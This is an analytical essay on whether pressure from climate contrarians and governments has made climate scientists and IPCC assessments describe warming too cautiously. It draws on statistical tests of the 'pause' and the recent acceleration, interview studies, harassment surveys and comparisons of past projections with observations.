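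Vera-Valdés repeated the test for 432 end dates to find when the acceleration became detectable, and corrected for the number of tests. By this stricter standard, it became detectable in mid-2023 in the NOAA record, in late 2023 in GISTEMP and in mid-2024 in ERA5, a European record. It was not yet detectable in HadCRUT or Berkeley Earth. A correction for much the same problem made the slowdown look ordinary.

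Other researchers disagree about the size of the increase. Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *The kinematics of global warming*, used data up to mid-2026 and estimated current rates of 0.28 to 0.50°C a decade, depending on the method. Sinclair (2026), in *Big if True*, quotes the abstract of a paper that found 0.40°C a decade for 2011–2025, twice the rate since 1971. Reschenhofer (2026), in *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming and the imminent breach*, also supports acceleration, but admits to "a bit of data snooping", which he considers unavoidable when building on earlier studies of almost the same data.

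Some experts remain careful. Sinclair reports that Andrew Dessler, who had told Lewandowsky that attacks made him water down his statements, wanted perhaps 30 years of data before saying anything definite. Live Science found Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, and Zeke Hausfather cautious about the new trend, and a post on RealClimate described only "some evidence for acceleration". Others are blunter, including the ecologist William Ripple, who helped lead the report covered in *Global Warming Has Nearly Doubled in Speed Since 2010, Major Report Finds* (McLendon, 2026). McLendon quotes him as saying that rapid destabilisation is "now a diagnosis rather than a warning".

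A proper comparison with the 224 papers on the "pause" would require counting the papers on acceleration in the same way. Even without that count, climate scientists clearly now treat fast warming as a major subject, so the asymmetry of the 2000s was not permanent.

This weakens the seepage hypothesis less than it may seem to, because the new spell of fast warming is much more unusual than the old one. The earlier rough calculation put the standard error of a 15-year trend at about 0.06°C per decade, and the table applies that figure to four estimates.

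| 15-year period | Difference from the long-term rate (°C a decade) | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2012, as the IPCC reported it in 2013 | –0.12 | 2.0 |
| 1998–2012, in the records of 2021 | –0.04 | 0.7 |
| 1992–2006, corrected for gaps in coverage | +0.14 | 2.3 |
| 2011–2025, in the paper Sinclair quotes | +0.23 | 3.8 |

The current spell of fast warming is so unusual that scientists would probably have studied it whatever contrarians were saying. A better test of the seepage hypothesis would be a fast spell about as unusual as the slowdown looked at the time. The years from 1992 to 2006 were such a spell, and they drew little comment. The latest figure may also overstate the acceleration. Sinclair points out that the period it covers just excludes the slow years and has the jump from the 2015–16 El Niño in the middle.

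People also have a reason to watch the current rate of warming that they didn't have in 2007. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, so governments now care when the world will pass that limit, and the date depends on the current rate. Foster and Rahmstorf expect it to happen by 2030, and the paper that Sinclair quotes puts it in 2028.

Scientists still present the two swings differently. PIK's *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015*, the press release for Foster and Rahmstorf's paper, says that a rising rate is within the scope of current climate models. Some papers on the slowdown opened by presenting it as a challenge to greenhouse theory. This contrast could be taken as evidence of seepage, but it has a simple physical explanation. Greenhouse theory leads scientists to expect warming, so a decade with almost no warming looks more like a contradiction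 than a decade with too much.

### The charge of policing research

Some scientists objected to the hypothesis because of how it might affect research. The journalist Keith Kloor discussed it in *The Science Police*, a 2017 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* about scientists who judge colleagues' work by its political effects. He wrote that Betts and others were astonished by the suggestion that climate scientists should ignore natural variability. Mike Hulme, a geographer at King's College London, told Kloor the paper implied that scientists were letting contrarian bloggers influence them. Hulme called the paper's criticism "a soft form of policing" because it faulted people for investigating something curious in the physical world.

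Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes replied in *Are Cops on the Science Beat?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that they had written "the exact opposite". One of their articles had a section on the merits of research on the "pause". They objected to the label and the weak statistics behind it. Kloor (2018) answered in *Science Police* that he had accurately reported how climate scientists reacted. He quoted Peter Thorne of Maynooth University in Ireland, who had commented in the *Guardian* that telling scientists not to investigate the slowdown was "downright disingenuous and dangerous".

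The seepage authors are right about what the papers say. Thorne was attacking advice they had not given, and a strong reaction to a paper does not prove that the paper was described correctly. But Hulme's complaint does not depend on a ban. A scientist who learns that a paper on the slowdown may be treated as a symptom of contrarian influence has a reason to choose another subject, even if the seepage authors say they welcome the research. They cannot easily dismiss this worry, since their own theory holds that scientists become cautious to avoid an unflattering label. The worry also needs evidence, and neither Hulme nor Kloor named anyone who had given up work on the slowdown because of the paper.

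When Risbey's review and its companion paper appeared, Betts made a more careful complaint in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research claiming ‘pause’ in global temperature increase never existed* (2018). He called their analysis useful but found it "quite concerning" that the papers accused climate scientists of confusing the public and holding back policy. He said research done in good faith deserves to be judged on its own merits. By that standard, the papers could criticise the statistics and the wording but should not hold scientists responsible for what politicians do with the results.

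Critics also have no way to show that the hypothesis is wrong if their objections count as examples of seepage. In their letter, the authors wrote that the "science police" label "facilitates the kind of seepage we recently observed", and Sou called Betts's critique a good example of seepage.

### Telling seepage from learning

Philosophers have debated the closely related question of when dissent harms science. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed in 2015 that dissent holds back knowledge if four conditions are met together: wrongly rejecting the established finding would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks accepted standards, it protects producers from risk by putting more risk on the public, and producers and the public are largely different people. In their account, scientists lose time to baseless objections, and they may also become afraid to defend their conclusions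 as firmly as they think right, which is very close to seepage.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that such criteria can reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. They fear that attempts to single out harmful dissent will discourage good criticism, and they would rather address the reasons people distrust scientists. A letter about Kloor's article in Issues in Science and Technology cites another philosopher, Philip Kitcher, who thinks some research is better left undone if others are likely to abuse the results. But he thinks censorship would do more harm than the research, so he leaves the decision to the researcher's conscience. Lewandowsky and his colleagues ask for less than Kitcher does, since they want scientists to do the research but describe it differently.

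Bob Carter's claim that warming stopped in 1998 plausibly meets Biddle and Leuschner's conditions for harmful dissent. It broke the field's standards by judging the trend from 1998–2005 alone, and if governments had believed it, much of the harm would have fallen on people who don't sell fossil fuels. But the debate that followed led to better estimates of natural variability and a fairer way of comparing models with measurements. Because even a bad argument can lead to good research, we can't tell from an idea's source whether scientists learned from it or gave way to it.

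The 2015 paper offers a more useful test of whether scientists had a "methodological or empirical argument" for changing their practice. By this standard, closer study of the Pacific counts as learning, because it answered a real question about the models. Calling slower warming a "hiatus" was probably seepage or carelessness, since nobody gave a scientific reason for preferring a word that means a stop. Treating a 15-year trend as a phenomenon in its own right is a mixed case, because the gap between modeled and observed warming gave some scientists an argument for it, but many papers did not use that argument.

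Another test is whether scientists would have accepted the same step if it had made warming look faster. They have mostly not done so for the recent acceleration. They have asked for significance tests, removed the effect of El Niño and corrected for repeated attempts, while few of the papers on the "pause" justified even their starting year. Criticism of the "pause" papers came before the work on acceleration, some of which refers to both problems, so the difference need not be a double standard that demands stricter proof for bad news than for good. Rebecca Killick, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, says in Lancaster University's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds* that the team calculated a minimum detectable change to add rigour to discussions of "potential surges or hiatus". One would expect a threshold that applies equally to fast and slow warming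 if scientists had learned from their critics, including those who proposed the seepage hypothesis.

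## What climate scientists report about the pressure

Published papers show how climate scientists described the slowdown, but not whether they felt pressure from contrarians. Richard Betts and Andrew Dessler gave opposite accounts of their own experience. Sharman, the geographer who faulted the seepage paper for not tracing the word "pause" to its source, asked 63 people in New Zealand and the United Kingdom about this pressure. She interviewed them between November 2012 and March 2014, as interest in the "pause" was surging.

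### More caution, but the same science

Thirty of the 63 were climate scientists, 16 in New Zealand and 14 in the UK. The rest included social scientists, journalists and people from industry and campaign groups. Sharman classed 17 of the 63 as "sceptical voices", such as contrarian bloggers and people associated with the Global Warming Policy Foundation. She chose climate scientists who differed in seniority, methods and public involvement, so the sample covers a good range of experience but is not random.

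Both countries had recently been through a bitter dispute. In 2009 someone released over 1,000 e-mails and documents from the University of East Anglia without permission, in what became known as Climategate. In New Zealand, a contrarian group asked the High Court to invalidate the official temperature record, and lost in 2012.

Sharman asked the climate scientists whether critics of mainstream climate science affected how they "do science". Of the 28 who answered, 19 said no, but 24 described other effects on themselves or on climate scientists in general. Sharman classes these as effects on scientific agency, meaning how scientists choose to act, rather than on scientific practice. One New Zealander said that critics "don't have an impact on how we do our science", but do affect "what we think about and how we provide explanations". The table shows the most common effects on agency.

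| Effect | New Zealand (of 14) | UK (of 14) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater caution | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Disruption of work | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| More attention to communication | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Defensiveness | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Reluctance to engage in public | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Awareness of being a target | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Scientists became more cautious in several ways. One British scientist wrote every e-mail as if a hostile stranger would read it some day. A New Zealander recalled that for a year after Climategate, scientists were "dotting every i three times over". Others took more care with press releases, and one thought the same fear had made the IPCC too conservative. Scientists whose work was disrupted mostly lost time answering claims in the media or, in New Zealand, preparing for the court case.

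Much of this caution is an effort to be accurate rather than hedging, which means stating a finding more weakly than the evidence warrants. A scientist who checks her error bars three times may simply get them right. One British interviewee said the pressure made scientists try to be "as unambiguous and accurate as possible". Some of the nine who saw an effect on practice described something closer to hedging. One said critics had trained scientists "to be far more conservative". Another, worried about being quoted out of context, said, "You can choose not to show things". Sharman did not count how many interviewees meant accuracy and how many meant understatement, so her figure of 18 is not a count of scientists who hedged.

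Her British interviews seem to conflict with Betts's view that his colleagues felt no pressure to play down the risks. Twelve of the 14 interviewees reported some effect on agency, and one said staff at "a big organisation like the Met Office", where Betts worked, were at high risk of attack. He could still be right, since a scientist can feel attacked and keep publishing alarming results.

Sharman prints seven descriptions of effects on practice, and none mentions the "pause". The caution in these interviews could explain timid wording, but fear of attack seems an unlikely reason to borrow the contrarians' term. A scientist who worries that contrarians will quote her out of context has good reason to avoid "hiatus", as some government delegates in Stockholm tried to do.

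### Why scientists might say their work is unaffected

Sharman doubts that scientists can separate practice from agency as neatly as they told her they could. A court case takes time away from research, and choosing which results to show is part of doing science. Some of the answers she classed as agency also look like effects on practice. Two scientists said that certain critics had sped up research, and one had moved into new areas of science.

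Sharman explains the neat separation using the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's idea of boundary work, the effort scientists make to mark off science from less authoritative kinds of knowledge. The public trusts climate findings because of the methods behind them, so a climate scientist who admitted that contrarians had changed those methods would give people a reason to distrust the results. It is safer to say that contrarians changed how she writes e-mails. Admitting to caution carries little risk, because people expect scientists to be careful. Sharman concludes that scientists were defending their authority in the interview itself, and that they draw this line more firmly when a public controversy threatens that authority.

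This is a good reason not to take the 19 denials at face value, but it does not show they were wrong. A scientist whose methods had not changed would give the same answer as one who was protecting her field. Sharman suggests that the nine who admitted an effect on practice may have felt less need to protect the field, so her explanation fits either answer. She acknowledges that the line might fall elsewhere if researchers used a survey or watched scientists at work.

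The sceptical voices were less sure of their influence than the scientists were. Only 56% thought they had affected climate science or climate scientists, whether through politicians, the media or personal contact. One believed that climate scientists now tried "harder to be more moderate". Many did not claim any influence, even though contrarians have an obvious reason to.

### Requests for scientists' e-mails

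Many US states have open records laws that let anyone request the e-mails of staff at public universities. Contrarian groups have used these laws against climate scientists. One group, the Energy & Environment Legal Institute, sued for the e-mails of Malcolm Hughes and Jonathan Overpeck of the University of Arizona. Hughes told the court that reviewing his messages had taken at least ten weeks, and that several colleagues now limited what they wrote to him. In 2016 the judge called the feared chilling effect "speculative at best". The courts eventually ordered the release of 13 years of the two men's e-mails, as Weather Underground's *Court Forces University of Arizona to Release Climate Scientists’ Traditionally Confidential Emails* (2018) reports.

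To find out whether such requests have a chilling effect, Ley (2018), in *Mobilizing Doubt*, interviewed twelve university researchers who had received them. Only three worked on climate; the others were in fields such as labour studies, biotechnology and public health. Eleven of the twelve initially reacted badly, using words like "panic" and "harassment", and seven found the request very disruptive to their work.

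Most of them changed how they communicated. Some moved sensitive conversations to the telephone or private accounts, and others stayed on university e-mail but were careful about what they wrote. One climate researcher stopped joking in e-mails in case someone took the jokes seriously, and another became more careful about joking.

But nine of the twelve reported no chilling effect on their research or on how they discussed their findings. Of the other three, one became wary of interviews and of messages from strangers, and another talked less openly about research ideas. The third, the only one who had fought the request in court, became more guarded about findings and about political activity outside work. The three climate researchers were all among the nine. They said the requests had not changed how they communicated their findings, and one said the experience had spurred them to do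 more.

Lewandowsky and colleagues cited these interviews in 2019 as a sign that pressure from political operatives could shape how scientists interpret data. They wrote that all the respondents had changed their means of communication and that many censored themselves. The first claim is nearly right, since Ley lists such changes for eleven of the twelve. The second is true of e-mails, but leaving out a joke is very different from changing how one interprets a temperature record. The climate researchers' answers about interpreting data are evidence against seepage.

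Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, and the sample may leave out those worst affected. One researcher refused an interview because she feared that the organisation behind the request would retaliate.

### Two scientists' own accounts

Dessler also received a request for his e-mails. According to Scientific American's *How to Cope When Activists Ask for Climate Scientists' Personal Emails*, he asked colleagues for advice, and the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt told him not to panic. Dessler told Lewandowsky that he could not help thinking the attacks had made him water down what he said. This is the plainest admission of hedging by any named climate scientist in the debate, but it is an inference about himself, and he did not mention a particular statement that he had softened.

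Kevin Trenberth of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) told Inside Climate News that denial campaigns "can absolutely influence what you do and what you write about". He meant mainly that they waste scientists' time, because people who should be publishing new research have to defend existing work. He also thought that being called an alarmist had some influence on scientists.

Both accounts are anecdotes. Dessler sent his to the paper's lead author, and Trenberth gave his to a reporter who was covering the paper. Climate scientists who felt no pressure had less reason to get in touch. Trenberth's remark also supports a different claim from Dessler's, since contrarians can take up a scientist's time without changing her conclusions.

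### Surveys of abuse

The campaign group Global Witness surveyed 468 scientists around the world who work on climate. Fazackerley (2023) and the group's own summary report that 183 of them, or 39%, had experienced online harassment or abuse because of this work. The share was 73% among those who appeared in the media at least once a month and 12% among those who never did. Of the scientists who had experienced abuse, 51% reported anxiety and 48% reported lost productivity, according to PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023).

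In Global Witness' *Global Hating* (2023), 41% of the scientists who had experienced abuse said it made them less likely to post about climate on social media, but 23% said it made them more likely to. The 41% amount to about 75 people, or 16% of everyone surveyed. The question was about social media, so the answers don't show whether anyone wrote more cautiously in a journal.

The sample may also overstate how common abuse is, because scientists who have received death threats are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about harassment than those who have not. Global Witness says in a note that the polling company YouGov collected and anonymised the answers, but it gives no response rate.

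Even so, climate scientists do face abuse, including those at the UK's Met Office. In 2023 Doug McNeall, a statistician there, told Fazackerley that arguing with abusive people online had affected his mental health. Betts, who had played down the pressure on British scientists eight years earlier, said that "outright hostility" had recently increased. Several scientists blamed changes at Twitter after Elon Musk bought it.

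According to *Two in five scientists report harassment and intimidation*, half of the climate scientists who had experienced intimidation saw it as an attempt to discourage particular research or to stop them speaking about it. The article, which covers scientists in many fields, adds that the perpetrators are often inside the scientists' own institutions.

### Pressure from employers and funders

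Employers and funders have power over scientists that hostile bloggers lack. Sharman found in her interviews that senior scientists and those at universities worried less about talking to the media than those at government-funded bodies such as the Met Office, who had to think of what one interviewee called their "pay-masters". If a Met Office scientist softened a press release in 2013, she might have been thinking of contrarians, ministers or both.

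In the United States, the two kinds of pressure have partly merged since Donald Trump began his second term as president in January 2025. The government now makes the contrarians' accusation itself. The New Republic's *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back* quotes Russell Vought, the White House budget director, calling NCAR, Trenberth's institution, "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country". The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut National Science Foundation spending on global change research by 97%. Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts* reports that in the summer of 2025 at least two federal agencies put employees on leave after they spoke out against research cuts, and that some of those employees later lost their jobs.

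Nearly 2,000 members of the US National Academies signed an open letter in 2025 warning of a "climate of fear". The signatories said researchers were responding by removing accurate terms, such as "climate change", from grant proposals and papers (quoted in WBHM's *Top scientists warn that Trump policies are causing a ‘climate of fear’*).

Three surveys give some idea of how common this has become. SciOPS, a survey programme at Arizona State University, questioned academic scientists in several fields. The American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2026) covers ecology, evolution and marine science. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* covers every discipline and includes questions about state laws that restrict teaching on race, gender and, in some cases, climate change.

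| Survey | Who answered | How they were reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciOPS, 2026 | 280 scientists at 131 universities | Random sample of a standing panel | 55% had edited keywords in research proposals |
| American Society of Naturalists, June 2026 | 977 members of scientific societies | E-mail to over 36,000 members, of whom about 3% replied | 51% reported a chilling effect on free speech |
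| Ithaka S+R, autumn 2025 | 4,003 researchers | E-mail to 225,663 addresses, with a 3% response rate | 20% had avoided some topics because of state laws or policies |

The last two percentages come from surveys with response rates near 3%, so they may not hold for researchers in general. Angry researchers may have been more likely to respond, and frightened ones less likely. SciOPS is more reliable because it drew its sample at random, though from people who had already agreed to take surveys. None of the three surveys gives separate figures for climate scientists.

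The SciOPS answers are also the most specific. In *Self-censorship, more stress, tougher recruiting*, Welch and Johnson report that almost half of the scientists had reframed research topics out of concern for their work or careers, 43% had told students or collaborators to be careful in public, and more than a third had abandoned planned research on at least one topic. Most of Sharman's interviewees described smaller changes, although the two studies asked different people different questions.

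They are deliberate, so they are not seepage as Lewandowsky and his co-authors defined it. A scientist who deletes "climate change" from a grant application knows what she is doing and why, and her beliefs about the climate need not have changed. She is more like someone who obeys an employer than someone who picks up a phrase from a blog. But the damage to knowledge could be greater, because a scientist who abandons a project publishes nothing from it, while climate scientists who wrote about a "hiatus" still published the temperature data.

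The older kind of pressure continues. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *2026 Impact Report* (2026) describes two cases from the same year. In one, the fund defeated a privately financed group that it accuses of trying to intimidate a researcher who studies fossil fuel companies' responsibility for climate change. In the other, it sued the administration on behalf of a scientist who had publicly defended research. Anyone studying American climate scientists' caution today has to ask which of the two pressures the scientists have in mind.

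### What asking scientists can establish

Interviews and surveys are good evidence of what scientists feel and what they do on purpose. Climate scientists in two countries told Sharman they had become more careful, and researchers told Ley they had switched from e-mail to the telephone. People can know such things about themselves, though they may exaggerate or forget them.

Seepage is supposed to happen without the scientist noticing. A scientist who had unknowingly picked up the contrarian framing of the "pause" would sincerely say that contrarians had not affected her work, and so would one who became interested in the slowdown only because of the temperature data. The 19 denials Sharman collected are therefore consistent with both explanations, and a larger survey would have the same problem.

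A scientist who says that pressure changed their statements does not settle the matter either, because people often guess at the causes of their own behaviour. Dessler may be right that the attacks made him water down his statements. He may also have become more careful with age, or because the evidence on some point was weak. If he softened his words knowingly, he was hedging deliberately, which doesn't require the unconscious process the seepage paper proposed.

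Researchers can learn more by looking at what scientists do. *Science under threat* (2026) does this for government pressure on economists. It uses the sudden appearance of official lists of unwelcome words, including "climate change", in February 2025 to compare the research topics of scholars who were more and less exposed to the US government. A similar study of contrarian pressure could take climate scientists targeted by an e-mail request or a campaign of abuse, and compare their papers and press releases from before and after with those of similar colleagues whom contrarians left alone. If the targets' wording became weaker while the evidence stayed the same, that would be a sign of hedging, even if they hadn't noticed it.

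## Whether climate assessments understated their findings

An assessment can understate a danger in its numbers or its wording. Later measurements will show whether the numbers were too low, but readers can judge the wording only by checking it against the evidence. Several researchers have concluded that the IPCC's reports are too cautious, and Lewandowsky and his co-authors cite this work as a sign that contrarians have affected climate science. But scientists have other reasons to be cautious, so their caution alone doesn't show that contrarians influenced them.

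### Hansen on scientific reticence

*Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007) is an early account of the problem. Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, described how a lawyer questioned him in a case that car manufacturers brought against California's air quality regulator. Hansen had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He could not think of one, although his conversations and e-mails with ice specialists had given him the impression that they were deeply worried.

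Hansen blamed scientists' reticence on the way science rewards people. In 1978 John Mercer had warned that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist gained more authority than Mercer did, and he thought that those who played down the danger also got research money more easily. The US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund Hansen's group after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels. He also believed that journals accept papers more readily if they are full of caveats. Most of this pressure came from funders, editors and colleagues, and Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that it had made anyone reticent.

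BioEd Online reported that Hansen's outspokenness had dismayed some other scientists, who found him impatient with the caution that science requires. His illustration of sea level rise shows why they might have been uneasy. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, which comes to about 5 metres this century. He said he could not prove that the doubling time was right. On that path the ice sheets alone would add 4 cm between 2025 and 2035, about as much as the sea now rises in a decade from all causes, so measurements over that decade will test his assumption.

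Others have argued that reticence protects scientists' credibility, because people stop listening to someone who cries wolf. *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) argues in reply that both Hansen and his critics overlooked that reticence is not only a matter of style. If this is right, reticence should show up in scientists' numerical estimates as well as in their wording.

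### The 2007 sea-level range

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues called the tendency to understate findings "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. One of their two main examples was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century.

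Scientists could calculate fairly well how much the sea would expand as it warmed and how much water melting glaciers would add, but they had much more trouble predicting how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would flow into the ocean. In the decade before the report, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet had changed much faster than in the models, so the IPCC could no longer rely on those models for the coming decades. It assumed that the ice would keep flowing much as it had been, and left any acceleration out of its range. It could instead have used the models with a warning, given several rougher estimates, or called its range a probable lower bound.

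In a passage reproduced on RealClimate (2007), the IPCC openly stated that the models did not include "the full effects of changes in ice sheet flow". It added in a footnote that the 2001 report would have had similar ranges if it had treated the uncertainties in the same way. Journalists still reported that the IPCC had reduced its forecast, and Hansen complained about this at the time.

Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several IPCC authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best possible decision with the information they had, and the rougher methods had not passed peer review in time. Brysse and colleagues find it equally plausible that the authors were too cautious, but concede that it is too early to know whether the range was too low. The immediate problem was that anyone who remembered only the range would not know that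 it excluded the most dangerous possibility.

The IPCC now handles that possibility differently. *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900*, a graph from its latest assessment, uses a separate dashed curve to show what could happen if unlikely but very damaging ice-sheet processes took hold. The caption states that confidence in projections of these processes is low. *Illustrative Multi Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea Level Rise* (Turner, 2023) reports that the same assessment included estimates of an eventual rise of more than 15 metres under very high emissions, which the assessment could not rule out. Scientists can evidently report a dramatic outcome without claiming to know how likely it is, even in a field that contrarians still attack.

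### How past projections have turned out

In 1996 the IPCC projected that sea level would most likely rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years. It rose by 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated other contributions by roughly 1 cm for the total to come so close.

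The error on ice sheets is in the direction that Brysse and colleagues would predict, but it may have nothing to do with reticence. In 1996 scientists knew too little about how warm ocean water can destabilise the Antarctic ice sheet from below to play it down. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, found that the projections agreed well with observations across 96% of the ocean's area. In that area, the projections tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water.

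The table shows the 1996 projection, comparisons that Brysse and colleagues collected from earlier studies, and the mismatch between models and measurements that the IPCC reported in 2013.

| IPCC report | Quantity | How the projection or simulation compared with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Temperature and sea level | Both rose less than projected |
| 1996 | Sea level over 30 years | Almost 8 cm projected, 9 cm measured |
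| 2001 | Sea level, 1993–2006 | Less than 2 mm a year projected, 3.3 mm measured |
| 2001 | Temperature, 1990–2006 | Measured warming was in the upper part of the projected range |
| 2007 | Summer sea ice in the Arctic | The ice shrank faster than in any of the models |
| 2013 | Temperature, 1998–2012 | 111 of 114 simulations warmed faster than HadCRUT4 |

Sea level and Arctic ice support the charge of understatement, at least for the reports of 2001 and 2007, but temperature does not. The temperature comparison that ended in 2006 covers almost exactly the unusually fast warming before the slowdown, and the one for 1998–2012 covers the slowdown itself, so both depend heavily on natural swings. A longer period is fairer, and the *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 review of new climate research that Brysse and colleagues discuss, found that the planet had warmed by 0.19°C a decade over 25 years,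 in line with the models.

Scientists also biased projections by leaving out processes they could not calculate well, which amounted to treating the effects of those processes as zero or unchanged. Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. Some of it will escape as the ground thaws and cause further warming, but as of 2009 no IPCC projection had allowed for this. The IPCC's authors also left a process out of the 2007 sea-level range because they could not calculate it well.

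Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons cover a small share of all climate projections. The studies they review also share much of their data, so they don't independently confirm one another. Using the hypothesis as a rule for adjusting the IPCC's figures would be a mistake. Raising the 1996 sea-level projection by half to correct for reticence, for example, would have given nearly 12 cm, which is less accurate than the IPCC's original figure.

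### New findings in four newspapers

If an assessment is unbiased, later research should raise its estimates about as often as it lowers them. Freudenburg and Muselli (2010) tested this in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*. They collected 137 articles about new climate findings, published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* during the two hottest and two coldest months of each year. They judged whether each finding made climate change or its consequences look worse than, about as bad as, or less bad than the scientific consensus of the time.

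| Years | Worse | As expected | Less bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 89 | 13 | 4 |
| 2008 | 28 | 2 | 1 |

In the four newspapers Freudenburg and Muselli studied, worrying findings outnumbered reassuring ones by 117 to 5. They used newspapers because contrarians distrust any selection of research made by the IPCC. They chose these four because an earlier study had found that most of the newspapers' articles on climate change presented the science as uncertain or in dispute. They reasoned that such newspapers would, if anything, report too many reassuring findings.

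Freudenburg and Muselli's own description of newspapers weakens that argument. They explain that climate change had become a political story, in which reporters quoted think tanks for balance, while specialist science reporters still covered new research and quoted other scientists. Bias in the political stories is weak evidence about which studies the science reporters chose to cover. They also note that a study may get more attention if it contradicts earlier estimates than if it confirms them. This could explain why so few articles reported that findings matched expectations and, if editors prefer bad surprises to good ones, why so few reported good news. Also, because they counted articles, a study that all four newspapers covered could count four times.

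They called their results an initial test and asked others to try different methods. Lewandowsky and colleagues later cited the study as showing that the IPCC's 2007 report was too conservative, but 106 of the 137 articles had appeared by 2002. The 31 articles from 2008 also suggest this, though they are a small sample for judging a whole assessment.

The study rests on a theory that Freudenburg and Muselli call the asymmetry of scientific challenge, a close forerunner of the seepage hypothesis. The theory holds that industry vigorously attacks findings that threaten it and leaves reassuring ones alone. Scientists who try to be fair to both sides then accept the reassuring findings too readily, because nobody has examined them as hard. Freudenburg and Muselli based the theory on the historian Paul Hirt's research on logging in US national forests. Hirt found that, partly because of this asymmetry,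 official estimates of sustainable timber harvests were more than twice what later scientists considered credible.

Unlike the seepage paper's explanation, this version does not require scientists to fear a label or misjudge what colleagues think, because uneven criticism is enough to make them understate their findings. But the newspaper test measures only the direction of the error. Later findings would also tend to be worse than expected if scientists were too cautious because of their training.

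### The IPCC's words for uncertainty

The IPCC attaches standard terms to many of its findings. A confidence term, from "very low" to "very high", reflects how strong and consistent the evidence is. A likelihood term expresses a probability, so "likely" means at least 66%. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw, Lewandowsky and a colleague (2019) counted 3,191 of these terms in the physical science volume of the 2013 report.

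Intermediate terms were the most common. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the 136 confidence terms ranged from low to medium, and 58% of the 120 likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The categories of greatest certainty made up at most 8% of the terms in any part of the volume. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" and contrast it with the overwhelming agreement among scientists that humans are changing the climate.

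The contrast is misleading, as their own explanation helps to show. The IPCC lets its authors state facts without an uncertainty term, so the count omits some of the firmest findings, including the statement that the Earth's surface has certainly warmed since the late 19th century. The report also breaks big questions into many smaller ones. Its authors state as fact that the combined effect of all influences on the climate since the Industrial Revolution has been to add heat. They then rate ten influences separately and give six of them low or medium confidence. The average of the terms therefore mostly reflects how many difficult details the authors discussed.

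"Medium confidence" is also the correct term when the evidence is of medium strength. Showing that the IPCC was too cautious would require checking how its findings held up. "Likely" would be the right word for 100 findings if about 75 of them proved true, but if 98 did, the IPCC should have used one of its stronger terms. Corey Bradshaw, who wrote the study with Herrando-Pérez and other colleagues, says in the University of Adelaide's *Study shows IPCC is underselling climate change* that the certainty is "in reality much higher than even the IPCC implies". He may be right, but the study cannot establish this because it counted words and did not check how the findings held up.

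The IPCC has also made a false claim in strong terms. Its 2007 assessment said Himalayan glaciers were "very likely" to disappear by 2035, which meant a probability of at least 90%. The intended date was about three centuries later. One bad error does not make the IPCC alarmist, but the scandal that followed gave its authors a reason to be careful in 2013.

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues also cite a 2015 comparison by Medimorec and Pennycook of the IPCC's 2013 volume and a report by the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change. The Heartland Institute, a conservative American think tank, organised this group of contrarians to answer the IPCC. Medimorec and Pennycook used software to count features of language in more than 995,000 words. The IPCC used more tentative words, such as "possible" and "might" (2.11% of its text, against 1.72% of the contrarians'), and fewer emotional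 words (2.49% against 2.71%). The contrarians' sentences had shorter openings and fewer abstract nouns.

These figures are good evidence against the charge that the IPCC writes more excitably than its critics, but weak evidence that it is unusually cautious, because the other report was a polemic whose authors had reason to sound certain. Medimorec and Pennycook said that a direct test would need a third report of similar scope from a field without political controversy. The closest comparison they had was an earlier count of hedging in leading cell and molecular biology journals, where hedges made up slightly more than 2% of words. The IPCC's 2.11% looks ordinary by comparison, though the documents and counting methods differ.

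### Separating the causes of caution

Brysse and colleagues attribute least drama mainly to the values scientists learn, which include admiring restraint and distrusting emotion. Scientists also usually require 95% confidence before announcing an effect, so they would rather miss a real effect than report a false one. To find out whether these values produce caution without industry pressure, Brysse and colleagues studied the 1980s and 1990s debate over whether a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. No company stood to lose from the answer, but many geologists resisted the idea, partly because it was so dramatic. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote in 1982 that his colleagues favoured explanations that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

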